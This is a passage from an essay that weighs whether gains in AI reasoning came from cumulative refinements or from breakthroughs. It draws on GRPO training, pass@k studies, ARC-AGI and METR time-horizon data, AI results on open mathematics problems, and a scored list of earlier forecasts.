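where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. These are the results for every possible number of right answers:

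| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. When every answer to a question is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, because no answer did better than the others. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a version of the algorithm that drops any group of answers without at least one right and one wrong answer.

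To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO was an ordinary efficiency improvement. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward a partial answer will earn. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. When DeepSeek carefully tuned PPO on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO. The researchers also tried more elaborate methods, grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers, but neither helped much. It seems the essential ingredients were simple: hard questions, reliable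 grading, a good base model and a lot of compute.

R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers over 10,400 training steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

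The base model had already had some exposure to such habits. Its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. But memorized problems can't explain the results, because the finished R1, which went through several further stages of training, solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training.

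### How much compute the gain was worth

Epoch AI estimated how many times more pretraining compute would match the gain from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and divided that by its estimate of the compute GPT-4o had used. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across that test and two sets of mathematics problems, the gain for early reasoning models was roughly 10×. The central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also about 10×, with results between 1× and 100×.

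If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a 10× gain equals about twenty months of growth. Measured against the compute developers can afford, the first reasoning models were a large improvement but not a breakthrough.

Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. They gained almost nothing at guessing where a photograph was taken, or on one test of creative writing. Scores on most of the other tests rose by more than five percentage points. The biggest gains came in subjects where a program can check the answer, as we would expect from the training method. Benchmarks disproportionately cover such subjects, so the share of real work that benefits may be smaller than these figures suggest.

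The estimate is also rough because it ignores other improvements made at the same time and depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Epoch AI also suggests that the gain may be larger than the transformer's on these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 352× figure, though that figure is for loss. The most serious problem is that a reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. About half the gain seemed to come from the training and half from the longer answers.

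However, extra compute at answering time does not help every model equally. In DeepSeek's tests on 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8%, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A vote among 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than one R1 answer but barely improved the score. On the 2024 AIME, even a vote among 64 answers only raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with R1's 79.8%. Voting doesn't let one answer build on another, so an ordinary model can't match R1 this way, however many answers it generates. More pretraining might have achieved something similar, if Epoch AI's curve holds that far.

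### Adding ability or drawing it out

If the base model could already solve the problems, reasoning training may only have made it do so more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. To reduce noise, they sample a larger number n of answers, count the c right ones, and compute

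pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one answer in 256 is right, pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@128 is 50%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and tested it on hard competition problems that they had held back from training:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
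|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely to be right on one attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solved more problems. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in coding problems and problems that include pictures. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model could not.

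Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They attribute this to the vast number of texts a language model could write. A program learning Go can start with random moves and still win sometimes, but random text almost never solves an equation. The model therefore has to rely on habits it learned in pretraining, and any answer that departs far from them is probably nonsense and earns no reward. By contrast, a small model distilled from R1's written solutions solved more problems in their tests than its base model did, however many attempts each was allowed.

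Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model with a thousand attempts can sometimes hit it by chance. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six from the AIME. Coding tasks are also nearly impossible to guess. But the checking was not perfect. One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

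The narrowing also looks less general than the conclusion suggests. With three of the six algorithms the researchers compared, coverage on the held-out problems was level or slightly higher after training. Their training runs were also short, and at 450 steps the model had written less than a tenth as many answers as R1-Zero wrote. The researchers leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base model.

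A different kind of experiment also supports the idea that training draws out ability a model already has. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 36.7%, or from 5 problems to 11. Changing only about a tenth of the parameters produced the same score. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The examples may still have taught it a new way of using that knowledge.

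The most direct reply is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). It first uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning trains the model to retain the new methods. This raised scores for both one attempt and 256 attempts in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The base model's ability therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what training can achieve. But the teacher supplied ideas that the model had not found alone, so the result is compatible with the finding that distillation adds ability and plain reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. It is also unclear where to find a teacher for the strongest models.

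Whether training adds an ability or draws out an existing one depends, in practice, on how many attempts the model can make. If errors compound as Todd describes, a model that gets 90% of steps right will finish a 200-step task in about one attempt in 1.4 billion. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will finish in more than one attempt in eight. Training adds no ability here if any eventual success counts, as in the logic of pass@k, but it does if the model must succeed with a practical amount of compute. Even 256 attempts are of little use unless something can pick out the right one, as a set of tests can for a program but not for a business plan. Yue and colleagues studied problems with solutions short enough for a base model to find by chance, where the case for a new ability is weakest.

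### Ord's estimate of the compute required

Even if reasoning training was a leap, developers may not be able to repeat it by spending more. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning improves language models very slowly for the compute it uses. He relied mainly on OpenAI's charts of scores on AIME problems. Letting o1 think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate fairly well, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

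To compare this with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time. Each new GPT, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same gain, so matching one of those jumps would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

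The early gains nonetheless took little extra compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated in July 2025 that the two were equal for its Grok 4 model. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase might be worthwhile for other companies, but that reinforcement learning would then stop providing gains for little extra compute.

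He also attributes much more of the first reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking than Epoch AI does. In one case, the trained model could effectively use reasoning chains about 30 times as long, and this improved its score far more than the training did at a fixed length. If he is right, part of what looked like a leap in ability came from choosing to use more computation on every answer.

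Ord's figures come mostly from one company's charts, and the original o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis. More importantly, he extrapolates the effect of doing more of the same training and doesn't allow for better algorithms, better training problems or stronger base models, any of which could change how quickly scores rise with compute. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. This suggests developers have found ways to progress without the enormous increases in compute that Ord thought they would need. That fits the cumulative view, although a second new method could have had the same effect.

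### Strong base models as a precondition

If Todd is right that reasoning training needs a fairly reliable base model, it should fail on weak ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

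DeepSeek later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, so size is not the whole explanation. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released the original model in August 2024, before o1, so its data can't have included o1's solutions. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 34.5% to about 75% on a set of MATH problems. These successes suggest that better training data can make up for a lack of size, and better data is one of the most ordinary kinds of improvement.

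The difference between DeepSeek's two uses of GRPO supports the same conclusion. In early 2024, GRPO added five percentage points on MATH, and a year later it added 62 on the harder AIME. The second run had a far stronger base model, but it also lasted much longer, allowed much longer answers and used a different test, so the comparison can't show how much the base model contributed. A cleaner experiment would apply the same training recipe to base models from successive years, starting with GPT-3, and record when it began to work.

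If the precondition is real, small improvements contributed to the leap without showing up in the scores people were watching. Mixture of experts and compressed attention made DeepSeek-V3 cheap enough to train and run, and years of work on data gave it enough mathematics to succeed occasionally. This supports the cumulative view, because it means that gains in a base model can build up unnoticed until a new method uses them. But someone still had to devise that method. Without it, GPT-4o solved fewer than one in ten AIME problems, and voting among dozens of its answers helped little.

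## What the record of reasoning performance shows

Scores on reasoning tests should climb gradually if many small improvements raise reasoning ability, and stay flat for years and then jump if only rare ideas raise it. But steady improvement can also produce a jump if nearly every question on a test is slightly too hard for the model at first. The score then stays near zero for years and rises sharply within months as the model passes the level of the questions. A jump is better evidence of a breakthrough if the questions vary widely in difficulty, or if scores jump on several tests at the same time.

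### The first ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In an invented example, the first grids contain green outlines, and the second grids are the same except that yellow fills any outline without a gap. If the new grid has two closed outlines and one with a gap, the solver should fill only the closed ones. The puzzles need no language and hardly any knowledge, and each has its own rule.

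GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4 stayed near zero even though OpenAI had used about a hundred times more compute to pretrain it. GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, or 9% on an openly published set. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). What he describes is very close to the definition of a breakthrough, and this record is the best evidence for the breakthrough view.

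The leap looks smaller once the details are considered. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The higher score took 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored between 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. The timing also fits poorly with the idea of a single leap, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had only matched an ordinary chat model on the puzzles. Most of the gain came within the next three months, from changes that OpenAI has not fully described.

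Also, only the language models' scores stayed flat. Chollet noted that simple programs that try huge numbers of possible rules could have solved up to half the puzzles years earlier. ARC Prize (2024) reported that during 2024 the best score in its competition, which allows little computing power, rose from 33% to 55.5%, and that a combination of many low-compute entries reached 81%. If a narrow search can do that well, a high score does not prove general reasoning, and GPT-4's low score may partly reflect how badly a text model handles grids.

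### Versions 2 and 3

ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the original format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. It has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on this version. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need, and reaches 100% only if the agent completes every level at least as efficiently as people do.

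These scores come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | 41–53% | under 3% | – |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
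| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Version 2 is a good test of how significant o3's leap was. Chollet had written that o3 overcame language models' basic inability to recombine what they know for a new task. If so, it should have done reasonably well on harder puzzles of the same kind, but ARC Prize measured its score at less than 3%. Later models improved in stages. xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16% in July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December, and Claude Fable 5 scored 89% in June 2026. Scores rose over that period without any company announcing a new method as important as reasoning training, which is what we would expect if the cumulative view were right.

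Some of the rise in scores may reflect familiarity with the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warns of a new kind of contamination. The testers give models each grid as numbers without explaining which number stands for which colour, yet Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning. It had evidently learned much about ARC in training, even if it had never seen the hidden puzzles.

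The competition shows a similar pattern, and more of its details are public. Its best score on version 2 rose from 24% in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025) to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on version 2 and 76% on version 3 on the public leaderboards. The entry runs offline on a few graphics processors, using an open model from Alibaba. Agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and a separate step revises their answers. Much of the remaining work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto small machines. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. That supports the cumulative view, though the entry started from a model that already reflected years of progress.

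Progress on version 3 looks more like a leap. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that correctly noticed an action's effect but built a false theory of the game around it. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this "a noticeable step-function change". Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on mechanisms and plans in an algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

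However, the score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7%. With an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. With the adapter, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so keeping earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move. This fits the theorems on chain of thought, since a model can build only on steps it can still read. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores in the standard harness as 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

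A harness can even provide much of the improvement that a new model would. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its parameters. The team reported these scores itself, kept the better of two runs on the harder games, and used games that anyone could study beforehand, so the figure probably overstates how well the method works. Still, an apparent jump in reasoning from July to September could have come largely from better use of abilities that models already had in July.

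The leaderboard also casts doubt on how general these gains are. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on version 2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on version 3. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap, but a model can clearly become very good at unfamiliar static puzzles while remaining very poor at unfamiliar games.

### METR's time horizons

ARC scores run from 0% to 100%, so they can't show steady growth for long. METR's time horizon has no upper limit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long skilled people take over each of a large set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is

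P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two numbers give b a value of about 0.8. On that curve GPT-5 would still complete roughly 23% of ten-hour tasks. A horizon is therefore nothing like a limit beyond which a model always fails.

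The horizon has grown faster in each successive period. The first three rows below come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
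| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10× |

The longest horizon of any model was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every 4.2 months.

The exact figures are less certain than the trend. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks thus produced an apparent speed-up almost as large as some of those in the table. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error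 in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024. Correcting for this would make their progress in those years look slower and the later acceleration larger.

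### What the change in slope means

The trend steepened slightly at about the time reasoning models appeared, which gives the breakthrough view some support. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Developers did increase it, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, without a very large jump along the way.

About 26 months passed between o1-preview and METR's November report. By a rough calculation, horizons would have grown about 14-fold in that time at the old pace of one doubling every 210 days, and about 66-fold at the faster pace of one every 131 days. The old trend would have taken another sixteen months to catch up. By this measure, reasoning training and everything else developers added since o1-preview sped up progress substantially but were not a breakthrough.

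That conclusion assumes that the old trend would have continued without reasoning training. A defender of the breakthrough view can reply that the trend was about to flatten and that reasoning training kept it going. Ward and colleagues found that horizons without written reasoning have been doubling only about once a year, which gives this reply some support. But nobody can observe the horizons that developers would have reached if they had put all their effort into the older methods.

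*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, offers a compromise. Like Toby Ord, it treats the easy early growth of reinforcement learning as temporary, and it predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. On that account, a new method speeds up growth only for a while, and the longer trend comes from something else. As of November 2026, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

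Progress also accelerated a second time, with no obvious invention behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study attributes most of the speed-up to AI taking over part of the research. If faster research can speed up progress this much, an acceleration around the time the first reasoning models appeared isn't enough to show that they caused it.

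Time horizons also mainly cover tasks that a program can check. METR's November report includes some that need judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at this kind of work too, but METR's Matt Putz expects a trend to remain hard to establish.

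### Mathematics in 2026

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra also solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. The January score suggests that performance improved very quickly over the fourteen months, but not all at once.

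Open problems are stronger evidence, since training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. AI settled several famous open problems in 2026.

In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős believed that for large n the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

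The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Faisal credits the proof, completed in November, to Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

In December a Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space in place, as a rotation in ordinary space does with its axis. The model built a transformation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

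These results rule out the claim that language models can only retrieve solutions from their training data. They also required long chains of dependent steps, where a single error would have invalidated the result. They are weaker evidence about whether models can form new concepts, which Rafael Harth and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen consider the real difficulty, because a model can build a counterexample by combining known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. It will take time to learn whether any of these proofs contains an idea that mathematicians adopt as a standard tool, as they did with Pontryagin duality.

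These results also don't show what kind of improvement made the difference. GPT-6 Astra's design is still secret, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described the internal model that produced its result, beyond saying that the model found the argument. Neither company has disclosed the training data, the amount of reinforcement learning or how much computation the model used before it succeeded. The results could come from a secret breakthrough or from many small refinements.

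### Familiar problems with a twist

Before 2026 much of the evidence against the models came from researchers who took easy problems and changed them slightly. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues published *Alice in Wonderland*, which tests models on questions such as "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Most models usually got it wrong, and even GPT-4o, the best of them, failed about a third of the time. Many of those models scored very well on standard reasoning tests.

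Later that year, *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed, though the problems required the same reasoning, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65% and o1-preview's by about 17%.

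Apple's 2025 study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Critics pointed out that listing the moves for the largest stacks would have exceeded the models' output limit, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Neither objection explains the failures on medium-sized stacks.

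The models in these three studies are now one and a half to two and a half years old, but results from 2026 are similarly mixed. The strongest models finish ARC's hidden games, which are far less familiar than a reworded school problem. On long sequences of variable swaps, however, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* found that leading commercial models were almost always wrong on the hardest cases. That failure resembles the Tower of Hanoi result, since both tasks require a model to apply a known rule hundreds or thousands of times without a mistake. It matters less in practice now, because a model that can write and run a program doesn't have to make every move itself.

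### Fodor's objection to benchmarks

In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability. Developers may train models on a benchmark's questions or close copies of them, and they favour improvements that raise its score. Even without this, a benchmark covers a narrow set of tasks. We can infer a lot about a person from an exam result because people who pass usually have related abilities. Language models learn differently, so the same inference may fail for them. Fodor takes their failures on slightly altered problems as evidence that it does fail.

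The ARC results for Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 support him, since the two models scored nearly the same on one test and very differently on the next. So does *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a 2026 study in which Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI employees' own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This shows that a top combined score on many benchmarks can overstate how useful a model is. It doesn't show that the models reason badly, because real work involves much besides reasoning, such as knowing what a colleague wants.

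Fodor's argument is weaker against the mathematical results, because no developer could have trained on the solutions. Altered-problem tests are also benchmarks, so if failing them is evidence that a model doesn't reason, passing them must be some evidence that it does. His argument is strongest against drawing smooth curves through scores and treating them as amounts of general reasoning. A rise from 5% to 50% need not represent more progress than a rise from 90% to 95%, so the shape of the curve is little evidence of whether the underlying ability rose smoothly.

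### How dated predictions turned out

Thane Ruthenis made the most detailed predictions for the breakthrough view. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he expected the models up to GPT-6 to bring useful refinements and "meaningless benchmark jumps", but "nothing paradigm-shifting". That now looks wrong, because GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new games more efficiently than most people, and AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

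His prediction is partly defensible because it was about what scale would achieve. He imagined GPT-6 as a model from around 2029 with roughly 10,000 times the compute of an earlier one, whereas other methods contributed an unknown amount to OpenAI's GPT-6. But he also predicted that reinforcement learning would produce tools for fixed environments that would "reliably fall flat on their faces" elsewhere. ARC's hidden games test that directly, at least in small, orderly environments, and the best models passed.

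His mathematical predictions were more cautious. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was too early. He expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to AI solving mathematics as a whole, and they haven't, but AI has come much closer than he expected. He also thought rival views would lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025, but they have become more plausible. His claim that reasoning training won't carry over to subjects without checkable answers remains open. METR's results on judgement tasks point to slow progress there, which partly supports him.

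Harth expected the number of sequential steps models can handle to grow at a steady rate. Adding one a month to the four he guessed for early 2025 gives about 24 by November 2026. Time horizons grew about 27-fold over nearly the same period, which would imply more than 100 steps if the two grew in proportion. This counts against his prediction but doesn't strictly refute it, because time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, not how many dependent steps they involve. Only Harth can score his private test of ten logic puzzles. The most important part of his view, about deriving new concepts, is still untested.

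Gary Marcus regards Astra as a vindication because it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long recommended (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). However, he had wanted developers to build this ability in, and Astra may have learned it in training. We can't tell which happened because its design isn't public. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and Epoch AI's test of office work supports that prediction so far.

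Forecasters who extended trends have also made mistakes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of that August, when the best model had about 75%. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too low, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR used different tasks to measure it.

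| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, December 2024: o3 may score under 30% on ARC version 2 | Under 3%, for the released model | Right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on a coding benchmark by August 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 97.6% on the hardest tier | Far too low |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI will need more actions than people in new games | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Wrong |
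| Cotra, January 2026: horizon of 24 hours by year's end | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026: slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Still about 10× a year in November 2026 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet | Open |

People who extended trends predicted sometimes too much progress and sometimes too little, while those who expected a barrier mostly predicted too little. But the accurate forecasts were about how well models would perform, and a forecaster can get that right without knowing whether the gains will come from small refinements or a few new methods. Most of the predictions about invention have not yet been scored. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with a new idea, not only applying known ones.

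## What each view implies for forecasts

If the cumulative view is right, forecasters can extend the trends in performance and debate how steep they are. If the breakthrough view is right, those trends will stop short of general reasoning, and its arrival depends on when someone finds the missing idea. That could happen soon, though people who hold this view often assume it is decades away.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

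In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander supposes that language models will never reach AGI and asks how different their successor would have to be. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the 2017 transformer, which descends from modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and before that from the multi-layer networks of 1967. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong approach but that the field could still reach AGI within deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning.

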